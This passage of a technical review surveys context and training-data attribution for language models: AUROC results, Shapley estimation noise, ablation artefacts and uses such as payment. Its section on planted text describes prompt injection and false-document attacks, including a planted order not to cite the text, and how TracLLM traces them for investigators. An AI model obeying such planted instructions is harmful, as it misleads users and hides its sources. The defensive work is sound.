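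Larger models can also detect the edit. Qwen2.5-14B gave the false year but questioned it in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. In one, it answered that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high. The test counts such answers as coming from the context. Without them, the model's rate of answers from memory would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. In a second check with the corrected test, the majority of three annotators agreed with 82.8% of the labels for this model. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage but questioned it.

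A deeper problem is that the label comes from the second run, while the user wants to know about the first. A model might take 1977 from its memory when the passage also gives 1977, and still switch to 1952 when the passage is changed to 1952. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that all tests that set the context against the model's memory show whether the model follows changed evidence, but not where the original answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) likewise objects that such tests confuse the origin of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict.

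### How well do attribution scores detect answers from memory?

Abbas and colleagues used their labels to test ten ways of detecting claims from memory, and reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. For example, if two claims from memory get ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the context get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the claim from memory is rated higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. For leave-one-out, a claim is suspicious if its probability barely falls when a passage is removed.

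The table shows five of the ten methods.

| Method | Lowest of six models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy at the disputed value, with and without context | 0.697 | 0.877 | 0.788 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed value | 0.671 | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| ConSens: effect of the whole context on the sentence | 0.619 | 0.751 | 0.699 |
| Leave-one-out, highest passage score | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.613 |
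| Support from the best-matching passage | 0.452 | 0.553 | 0.514 |

The two best methods compare the model's token probabilities with and without the context, only at the disputed value, such as a year. They use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the model learned the year in training, it already gives one answer a high probability without the context, so adding the context changes little. Scoring the whole sentence weakens the signal, because only one of its dozen or so tokens is in dispute. But a real user wouldn't know which token to check. When the program had to search all the numbers in an answer for the most suspicious one, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

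With 64 ablations per claim on the same model, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605). This is compatible with guessing, but also with a weak signal, since only 35 of the claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage withdraws support without forcing the model to choose between two values. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value, the drop is small whichever source the model used.

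ContextCite does much better when the context contradicts the model's memory. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages edited to contradict answers it had given without any context, and ContextCite predicted which answer the model would choose with an AUROC of 0.868 on 112 questions. This is expected, because removing the passage takes away the only support for an answer copied from it but doesn't affect an answer from memory. If the passage and the memory agree, both kinds of answer can remain after the passage is removed.

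Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal states reveal what was in its training data. They used an OLMo model and 1,000 items, half of them known to be in that data. The signal identified the training items with an AUROC of only 0.508, close to guessing. It did predict the model's choices in conflicts, scoring 0.718 on a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. A method could therefore pass the test in one of the two main studies and fail the other, because the labels in WMDP-Cyber++ record what was in the model's training data, while value substitution records what the model does in a conflict.

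The last row of the table covers verifiers, which are models trained to judge whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues argue that no such check can work, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That is convincing for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because after the substitution the cited passages contradicted every claim from memory. A good verifier should have detected this, but on Qwen2.5-7B the verifier rated the claims from memory as better supported than those from the context, at 0.329 against 0.214. The poor result therefore seems to be at least partly due to verifiers failing to detect a wrong year.

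### What the model knew and what it used

Even the best signals mostly detect whether the model knew the value. Without any context, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 claims but not for the other 205. It answered from memory for 29 of the 220 (13.2%) and 6 of the 205 (2.9%), so knowing the value made an answer from memory more than four times as likely. But it followed the edited passage for the other 191 claims where it knew the value.

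Comparing probabilities with and without the context can't reliably separate the group of 29 from the group of 191, because the model gives both groups a high probability even without the context. Among the claims the model already knew, the AUROC of the change in entropy fell to 0.651. Signals measured only with the context present were no better than guessing on five of the six models, because once the passage is in the prompt, the model gives the value a high probability wherever it came from.

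The model's internal states may contain more information than its output probabilities. Brink and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict whether a name came from the passage or from the model's memory. To avoid conflicts between the two, they made sure each name had only one possible source. They deleted a name from the passage if the model could recall it without help, and left it in otherwise. The probes reached macro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and were 92% to 99% accurate on two other question sets. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the answers, but not most, could be predicted from wording alone.

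When both sources could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Nobody has independent labels for these cases, which are the ones where ablation fails. The figure is close to the 87% of known claims for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passage, but the questions differed and the match may be a coincidence. An unrelated sentence that contains the right answer can also mislead the probe, whose score fell to 0.724 when the passage included one. The probe needs access to hidden states and must be trained again for each model, so someone who has only a company's API can't use it.

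### Why flagging did not pay

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 might still seem good enough to warn users about suspicious citations. Abbas and colleagues worked out when this would help. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost c. A correct warning then saves c, so the average gain per warning is

precision × c − (1 − precision) = precision × (1 + c) − 1

where precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Warnings are worthwhile only if precision is above 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, that means more than half of the warnings must be correct. The best precision on any model was 0.45.

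The precision is low mainly because these claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector flags half of them along with a tenth of the rest. It gives 40 correct warnings and 92 false ones, for a precision of 30%. If 400 of the claims came from memory, the same detector would have a precision of 77%. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each kind of claim is.

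The conclusion also depends on how heavily a missed claim is weighted against a false warning. Equal weights are hard to justify, because a false warning only makes the user check a sound citation, while a missed claim leaves them with a false account of where the information came from. When a missed claim counted three times as much as a false warning, warnings reduced the weighted error total by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less on the other five models. The largest reduction was 46%, again on Qwen2.5-14B, but it required a ratio of five to one and warnings on 35% of all claims, so many that few users would keep reading them.

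### Tracing a fact to the training data

If a model did answer from memory, the next question might be which training documents it learned the fact from. Changing the prompt can't show this, because every ablation uses the same model weights. The equivalent experiment is to change the training set, train a new model and see whether it still gives the answer.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with small image classifiers. They trained 300,000 of them, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. For each test image, they then fitted a regression like ContextCite's, with training images as the sources and training runs in place of model calls. The fitted formulas predicted that, for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images would make the classifier get that test image wrong. Each training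 run took 17 seconds on one GPU, so all of them would take about 59 days on a single GPU. Two runs on identical data can give different models, so the result describes what a training procedure tends to produce.

Even small experiments on language models take a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data for GPT2-small, which is very small by current standards. This took 2,550 runs to average out the randomness of training. Researchers therefore estimate a training document's effect from gradients, which show how training on it would adjust the model's weights. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for models with up to 110 billion parameters.

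These estimates are also less reliable for repeated facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50.

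## How much do the scores change when the measurement is repeated or varied?

Two runs of the same method on the same response can rank the sources differently. The model may write a different answer when given the same shortened context again, the program may draw different random ablations, or the tracer may remove text in another way, such as masking it instead of deleting it. Holding two of these factors fixed lets the tracer measure the effect of the third. Extra model calls reduce the noise from random answers and random ablations, but they don't remove differences caused by choosing masking over deletion.

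### Random answers

Suppose a tracer who sees only text sets v to 1 if a new answer gives the bridge's opening year as 1937, and to 0 otherwise. If the model gives that year half the time, the difference between two versions of the context, with n answers for each, has a standard error of

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

The standard error of the difference between two prompts is about 0.71 with one answer each and 0.07 with 100 each. The difference can't be larger than 1, so a single pair of answers gives almost no information about it. Even 100 answers each leave a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14, and getting to ±0.05 takes about 770 each. Scoring the original response by its log-probability avoids this problem.

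*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how random answers affect the axioms of the Shapley value. Efficiency can fail if the program asks the model again each time it needs v for the same combination. Suppose the model always answers 1937 when the context contains sentence B, never when it contains neither A nor B, and half the time when it contains only A. The Shapley values of the average outcomes are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The calculation adds v for "only A" in A's score and subtracts it in B's, and these terms cancel in the sum of the scores only if both use the same number.

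| Answer with only A, when scoring A | Answer with only A, when scoring B | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 1937 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1937 | Another year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Another year | 1937 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another year | Another year | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores should sum to 1, the change from an empty context to a full one. Caching restores this sum by storing the answer for each combination and reusing it, so only the top and bottom rows can occur. But neither row has the right scores. Caching keeps only one random draw, and Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is.

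Caching reduces the number of calls, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten sources. It doesn't make any single score more accurate, because each source's score uses every combination exactly once with or without a cache. A tracer could use the saved calls to get ten answers per combination and store their average, which would cut the random error to about a third and keep the sums correct. The tracer has to store the average because two separate averages for the same combination will usually differ.

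Naudot and colleagues checked whether four methods satisfy three axioms. Their sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring sources while leaving all text outside the group in place, then averages the values over the groups.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answers each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
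| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker guarantees than they appear, because the proofs assume exactly equal measured values, which sampled answers rarely produce. A sentence that has no effect on the model can still get a nonzero score because the answers with and without it happen to differ. A cache doesn't prevent this, since it stores those two answers separately.

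The experiment in *llmSHAP* used GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, which makes sampling only slightly random. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which served as the sources, and asked for the likely disease. The value function was the similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. Naudot and colleagues compared each method's scores with those from the uncached Shapley calculation. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement was steadiest for the cached Shapley calculation, less steady for a sliding window of three, and least steady for leave-one-out.

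This evidence about repeatability is limited. The uncached scores used as the standard were noisy, so a method's scores could differ from them and still be closer to the average outcome. A more random setting or a longer answer could also change the results.

Even the meaning of a single comparison is in some dispute. Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that an existing method for working out what a model would have written under another prompt relies on an ambiguous interpretation of these models. Comparing how often each answer appears over many runs can avoid the dispute, because it doesn't require matching one particular answer to another.

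### Random ablations

With a fixed response and log-probabilities, the remaining randomness comes from the choice of ablations. Consider again two sentences, A and B, that both date the bridge. A raises v by 4 in the half of the random orders where it comes before B, and by 0 in the rest, which is a standard deviation of 2. Averaged over m orders, its score has a standard error of 2/√m:

| Random orders | Score of A, with standard error |
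|---|---|
| 4 | 2 ± 1 |
| 25 | 2 ± 0.4 |
| 100 | 2 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 ± 0.06 |

With four orders, there is a one in eight chance that one sentence gets all the credit and the other none. The tram line sentence gets exactly 0 in every run, because sampling error in this method comes entirely from interactions between sources. A tracer can estimate the error from one run by dividing the spread of a source's contributions by the square root of the number of orders.

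*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used only four orders per case to explain how language models judged financial records such as loan applications. Even this took about 440 model calls for a record with 21 inputs, because the study replaced each missing input with values from five typical records.

The most detailed evidence on repeated runs comes from older classifiers. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) scored the tokens of 500 texts from each of two datasets, using five random seeds. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative, and the other predicted whether one sentence implied another (MNLI). The table shows the average rank correlation between two runs and how many of the top five tokens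 they shared.

| Method | Yelp, correlation | Yelp, shared top five | MNLI, correlation | MNLI, shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

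With 200 samples, two runs on a Yelp review shared about one of their top five tokens. Permutation sampling looks good with only 25 orders, but each order needs a model call for every token, and 25 orders took longer than 8,000 KernelSHAP samples on both datasets. Stability was much lower for inputs of about 20 tokens than for very short ones, and it generally kept falling as texts got longer. Yang and colleagues also found that two runs can give numerically close scores but almost unrelated rankings. With 25 samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was 0.04.

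These results are a reason for caution when scoring a long prompt token by token, but they provide little evidence about scoring a short list of documents. Nematov and colleagues did use generated text in their experiments, and KernelSHAP's scores for ten documents had a correlation above 0.95 with exact Shapley values after 100 calls. If the errors in two such runs were independent, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.9.

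A method can also be repeatable without being more accurate. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), SHAP gave identical scores in every run on two deterministic detectors, while LIME's scores varied because it drew new perturbations each time. The difference in consistency between the methods was smaller when the document was changed slightly than when the same document was run again. A fixed random seed would have made LIME repeatable too, but only by reusing the same unrepresentative sample.

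In many experiments on generated text, such as those with TokenSHAP, both the combinations of input parts and the model's responses vary randomly between runs, so a change in the scores could come from either. Querying the model again with the same combinations would show how much comes from the responses alone.

### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words often leaves text unlike anything the model saw in training. If "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad", the change in output reflects both the missing words and the broken grammar. More samples don't help, because they only measure the response to broken text more precisely. The alternatives have problems of their own, as removing the year from "The bridge opened in 1937 after four years of work" shows:

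| Method | What the model reads | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The bridge opened in after four years of work | The grammar breaks |
| Masking | The bridge opened in _ after four years of work | The model sees an unusual symbol and can tell that something is missing |
| Fluent replacement | The bridge opened in spring after four years of work | The replacement adds information |

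Each version gives a score relative to a different baseline, so none of the three scores is correct on its own. Deleting whole sentences does less damage but can still leave "It took four years" with nothing for "it" to refer to.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to keep LIME's regression while avoiding broken text. For each chosen set of words to keep, a language model replaces the other words and leaves the kept ones unchanged. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 versions of a text and to change it in the other half. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase the text freely, which could change the tone, grammar and vocabulary at once.

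Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on BERT classifiers, using 50 short texts from each of three datasets. People had marked the words that justified each label, and the table gives the AUROC for how well the scores picked out those words.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
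| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients (uses model internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three, but this doesn't show that fluent replacement reveals more about the classifier. LIME-LLM more often masks words that already seem important, and the language model that fills the gaps is given the label to preserve or change. What that model has learned about sentiment or grammar could therefore bring the scores closer to human judgment, whatever the classifier relied on. The results also depended on which language model was used. On film reviews, the AUROC was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

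LIME's results are also hard to explain by broken text alone. Pure noise would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so 0.255 suggests that something systematic pushed the marked words down the ranking. Deletion is an especially poor test for ungrammatical sentences because it creates new errors of the kind the classifier is meant to detect.

The experiment didn't measure whether LIME-LLM's scores repeat from run to run, and it didn't cover generative models. Fluent replacement would also complicate context attribution, because a language model filling the gap in "The bridge opened in _" might supply the right year from its parametric memory, or a wrong year that the target model then copies.

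Researchers have also tried to limit the damage without rewriting the text. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady) uses a sentence's grammar to restrict which combinations of words the calculation considers. *Noiser* keeps every word and adds limited noise to the tokens' embeddings. It did better than existing methods in tests with six language models and three tasks. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the altered embeddings may not correspond to any real words, so the input can still be unusual in a way a reader wouldn't see.

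### High scores for words that carry little information

Unimportant words can get large scores, and this result also depends on how text is removed. Mohammadi (2024), in *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, asked a language model to choose between two flights that differed in price and travel time. Articles, prepositions and the word "flight" got large scores although they revealed almost nothing about the options, an effect Mohammadi called "token noise". Adding blank lines after the question could also change the choice. With no blank lines, the model almost always chose flight A. As the number rose to 200, the probability of choosing flight B fluctuated unpredictably, sometimes exceeding 0.6 before dropping back towards zero.

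In a later version, Mohammadi tested four newer open models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The value function was the log-odds of "A" against "B", taken from the model's probabilities, so random variation in the answers did not affect it. The program treated each of the 49 parts of the flight prompt as a source and replaced missing words with underscores. It used 1,000 random orders of the sources and reported the sampling error.

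The prices and travel times still received less than half of the total credit, counting positive and negative scores alike. For Qwen, this remained true with other replacements for the missing words. But the prices and travel times made up only four of the 49 parts, so equal scores would have given them just 8.2%. The rest included the option labels and the instruction to answer with a letter, which are essential to the question. In the later version, Mohammadi no longer treats the credit given to these parts as an error. The blank lines are better evidence of a problem, because they changed the choice without changing the question.

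Sampling error can exaggerate this kind of result when researchers add up the scores' absolute values. If the other 45 parts all had a true score of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the absolute values would average about 0.08, and noise alone would produce a total of 3.6. This should be a minor problem with 1,000 orders but might not be with four.

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested the effect of an uninformative token. They asked two models to complete "3+2=" after every combination of a set of instructions and worked examples, 8,192 in all. One of the instructions was a single underscore. It had no clear effect on Mistral-7B, but it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's probability of answering "5" by about five percentage points on average, compared with about 67 points for "Pretend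 you're a math expert". The effect on GPT-OSS-20B is a reason not to treat underscores as a neutral way of masking text. Replacing most of a prompt's words with underscores could have a much larger effect.

Mohammadi's later version also includes a test that avoids incomplete prompts. Its sources are edits, such as changing "costs" to "is priced at" or adding a space, and one real change to a price. Every combination of edits is a complete question that a person could have written. The flight version has only 2,048 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact. They show which wording changes affect the choice, not which existing words produced it. With retrieved documents, a tracer could similarly swap a document for an unrelated one of the same length. This keeps the prompt's usual form but may add a distraction.

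### Small edits to the original text

A typing error in the input can change which word ranks highest, even without random answers or random ablations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for text classification in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They scored words by leave-one-out, made small edits such as swapping letters or deleting words, and scored the words again. Across 64,800 cases, they compared encoders, which read a whole text at once and are common in classifiers, with decoders, which generate text token by token. The decoders ran without random sampling where possible.

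| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The encoders kept the same label in at least 99% of cases, so a stable answer doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. The decoders' explanations were much more stable, but the smallest decoder was more than 50 times as large as either encoder, so the difference may come from size, design or both. On a small subset with BERT, LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases and leave-one-out's in 59%.

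Zhang and colleagues' way of counting changes may have exaggerated the gap. Their published formula compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word would count as a change even if the same word still ranks first. If several words tie, the rule picks the leftmost. A very confident model whose probability barely moves when any word is removed could therefore appear stable, with the first word picked each time. Checking that the label stayed the same doesn't rule this out.

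A changed explanation can still be correct, because the scores should change if an edit leads the model to rely on a different word. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* makes the same point about rewritten documents, which can keep their label even when the detector bases it on something different. Swapping two near-duplicate documents can also change their scores, because the model then copies its wording from the other one.

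Zhang and colleagues caution that open-ended generation may follow a different pattern, and there is little direct evidence about it. *llmSHAP* used generated answers, but only short ones from one model. The other stability tests described here mostly measured a label, a single letter or a single digit, while a long response contains many statements that can each depend on different sources. A tracer can get some evidence for a particular statement by scoring it five times, with new ablations each time, then repeating one of those runs with the same ablations but with unrelated text in place of each removed source. If the top source changes among the five runs, the tracer needs more ablations. If it changes only when the replacement text is used, more ablations won't help, because the ranking depends on how the tracer removed the sources.

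## Which uses of the scores does the evidence support?

Some uses of the scores tolerate more noise than others. Someone looking for the one document that caused a false answer needs only the top of the ranking to be right, but setting what ten publishers earn requires every score to be right, because each error costs somebody money.

### Checking and improving answers

One way to check a statement is to ask whether the sentences that led to it also support it. If they don't, the model may have misread something, as with the bridge that supposedly opened in 1933. Cohen-Wang and colleagues automated this check with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

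1. The model answers the question from the full context.
2. ContextCite scores the context sentences, using 256 model calls.
3. The model merges the question and its answer into one self-contained statement.
4. The model reads only the top-scoring sentences and judges whether the statement follows from them. Its probability of answering "yes" is the verification score.

On both datasets, this score separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than it did when the model reread the whole context. The full context was the only baseline, so a way of picking sentences that needs less computation, such as semantic similarity, might have helped as much. The check also can't detect an error in the source. If a retrieved page has the wrong date and the model copies it, the statement can pass because the page supports it. A true statement that the model wrote from parametric memory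 can fail, because the top-scoring sentences may be unrelated to it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer again from the top-scoring sentences alone, keeping between 2 and 16 sentences for HotpotQA and between 8 and 128 for Natural Questions. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose on both datasets. This is a little surprising, since these sentences were behind the original answer, which may have been wrong. They suggest that a model can find the right sentences and still misinterpret them because irrelevant text distracts it. Cutting the context helps with that problem, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences to begin with. A stronger model that is harder to distract would presumably gain less, and 256 calls is a lot for improving one answer.

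If the scores are used to train a search system, they don't have to be computed for every answer. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a search system to prefer passages with high scores, which come from removing random passages and fitting a LIME-style regression to the model's output for the correct answer. With the standard retriever BGE, this training improved Llama-3-8B's results on eight of ten datasets, including a rise from 41.6% to 47.0% on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-3B it improved results on seven, but accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, fell from 70.6% to 62.3%. Random errors in single scores should matter less here because training averages over many examples. The method also generates new training questions, so the scores may not account for all of the improvement.

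### Finding planted text

Web pages and documents can contain text that somebody put there to change a model's output, either an instruction to the model or a false claim. Once a bad output has come to light, an investigator wants to know which text caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked planted instructions first more than 95% of the time. The detailed results vary more:

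| Model | How the planted text was produced | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | By hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | By automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | By automated search | 91 | 99% | 100% |

Only the Llama result is above 95%, and it accounts for most of the cases. In one of the misses, the planted instruction changed only a detail of an otherwise normal answer, so most of the answer still depended on the genuine text. In another, the model refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a man who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

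This task suits perturbation unusually well. The planted text has a large effect, and the model would rarely produce the same output from memory, so removing the text usually makes the output disappear. But every context in the test contained planted text, and a clean context would also have a top-ranked sentence. The result therefore supports using ContextCite to find the cause of a known bad output, but doesn't show that it can detect whether someone has tampered with a context.

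Several planted copies make the search harder, just as repeated facts do. With five copies, a random half of the context lacks all five only about once in 32 ablations. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed a search for long contexts that also has to deal with this problem. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. Here that gives eight groups of 25 passages.
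2. Score each group as a single source and keep the best five.
3. Split each of these in half and score the new groups, leaving the discarded passages out of the context.
4. Repeat until five single passages remain.

This takes six rounds with at most ten groups each. With 20 random orders per round, permutation sampling needs at most about 1,200 model calls, many of them on shortened contexts. Scoring all 200 passages separately would take about 4,000 calls.

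TracLLM runs this search with three scoring methods: leave-one-out, permutation sampling, and the probability of the output when a group is the only context. It doubles the leave-one-out scores, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. For permutation sampling, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, because some passages matter only in certain orders. "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to establish that Alice is taller than Charlie until "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also present, so averaging over all orders would dilute its effect. The resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and don't add up to the total change in v, which is harmless in a search but would be a problem for dividing payment.

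Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For two of the datasets in the table, they inserted an instruction at five random places in a long document. For Natural Questions (NQ), they added five false documents per question to the database from which the system retrieved 50 documents. Precision is the share of the five reported passages that contained planted text.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | NarrativeQA, precision | NarrativeQA, seconds | NQ, precision | NQ, seconds |
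|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.21 | 464 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.68 | 456 | 0.71 | 1,043 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.78 | 648 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.96 | 645 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out failed, as it usually does with copies, but trying each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time. It worked here because every planted copy could produce the output by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted only one text, trying passages alone found 84% of the instructions and 78% of the false documents, compared with 93% and 92% for TracLLM. When two planted texts worked only in combination, it found 14% of the instructions and 36% of the false documents, compared with 95% and 91% for TracLLM. An investigator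 could reasonably try each passage alone first and run TracLLM only if none of them reproduces the output.

Asking a model which passages it used is faster still, but less safe. GPT-4o identified false documents with a precision of 0.77 to 0.88, about the same as TracLLM. Its precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.55 when the planted text also included an instruction not to cite it. TracLLM is harder to manipulate this way because it measures the text's effect on the model's output and doesn't rely on the model to report its sources.

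Removing the passages that TracLLM reports directly tests whether TracLLM found the cause. With three planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 77% to 96% of cases before removal and in at most 3% afterwards. With false documents, the success rate fell from 39–68% to 7–19%. The model gave 5% to 17% of these wrong answers without any attack, so most of the rest probably had another cause. If there are more than five planted texts, the investigator can remove the first five and search again until the output changes.

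TracLLM always reports five passages, so when there is only one planted text, about four of the five contain none of it, and someone still has to read them. On a server with powerful GPUs, it also took almost 11 minutes per output on NarrativeQA, where documents average 18,000 words. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend it for investigations and debugging, where speed matters less.

### Dividing payment among publishers

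Websites lose visitors when an AI system answers the question itself. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that users click through on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% without one. If AI companies pay publishers instead, they need a rule for dividing the money. Shapley values look suitable because they add up to a fixed total, but calculating them by ablation for every answer would take a lot of computation.

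Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, avoid ablation altogether. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set of sources is

v(S) = Σ wₖ × (the highest support for point k from any source in S)

where wₖ is the weight of key point k. Because Shapley values are additive, the program can divide the credit for each point separately and add the results. Suppose three sources support a point at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. All three reach 0.3, so they share that part equally and get 0.1 each. Two of them share the next 0.3 and get 0.15 each, and the best source gets the last 0.3 alone. The Shapley values are therefore 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to 0.9. This takes only sorting and simple arithmetic. With six sources and two key points, the model makes 12 ratings, while the exact calculation for an ordinary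 value function needs a new answer and a grade for each of 64 combinations.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley with GPT-4.1 nano on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, a set of web searches. Each question came with six sources, and two people marked the relevant ones. The study compared the sources each method picked with the marked ones using the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. On MuSiQue, MaxShapley scored 0.88 with 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values, and KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do about as well. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with people better than the exact values did. Its ranking of the sources correlated strongly with the exact one on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but only moderately on MS MARCO, where even human readers found some of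 the sources confusing.

The exact values are an imperfect standard because they depend on a model's grades for whole answers. In one case, the model graded two answers with the same meaning 0.3 and 1.0. More fundamentally, MaxShapley measures whether a source supports the answer, which makes it a corroborative method. If an article states a fact in the answer, its publisher gets paid even if the answering model did not use the article. That may be acceptable for payment, but the scores are not evidence of what influenced the answer.

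In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) remove documents and generate a new summary from the rest. They asked two questions about each of 24 Amazon products and had GPT-4o summarise the eight most relevant reviews for each question. The value function is GPT-4o's rating of the new summary, from 0 to 10, for how much relevant information it covers. Computing exact Shapley values for one question requires 255 summaries and costs about $1.30.

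Their shortcut, Cluster Shapley, groups reviews with similar embeddings, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and splits each group's value equally among its reviews. Combining eight reviews into six groups cuts the number of summaries needed from 255 to 63. The table compares several rules with the exact values, which averaged 1.08 per review. The table also includes Cluster Shapley at three settings, from large groups to small ones.

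| Rule | Average error | Average percentage error | Share of the exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment | 0.33 | 158% | 0% |
| Payment by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | 0% |
| Cluster Shapley, large groups | 0.22 | 24% | 8% |
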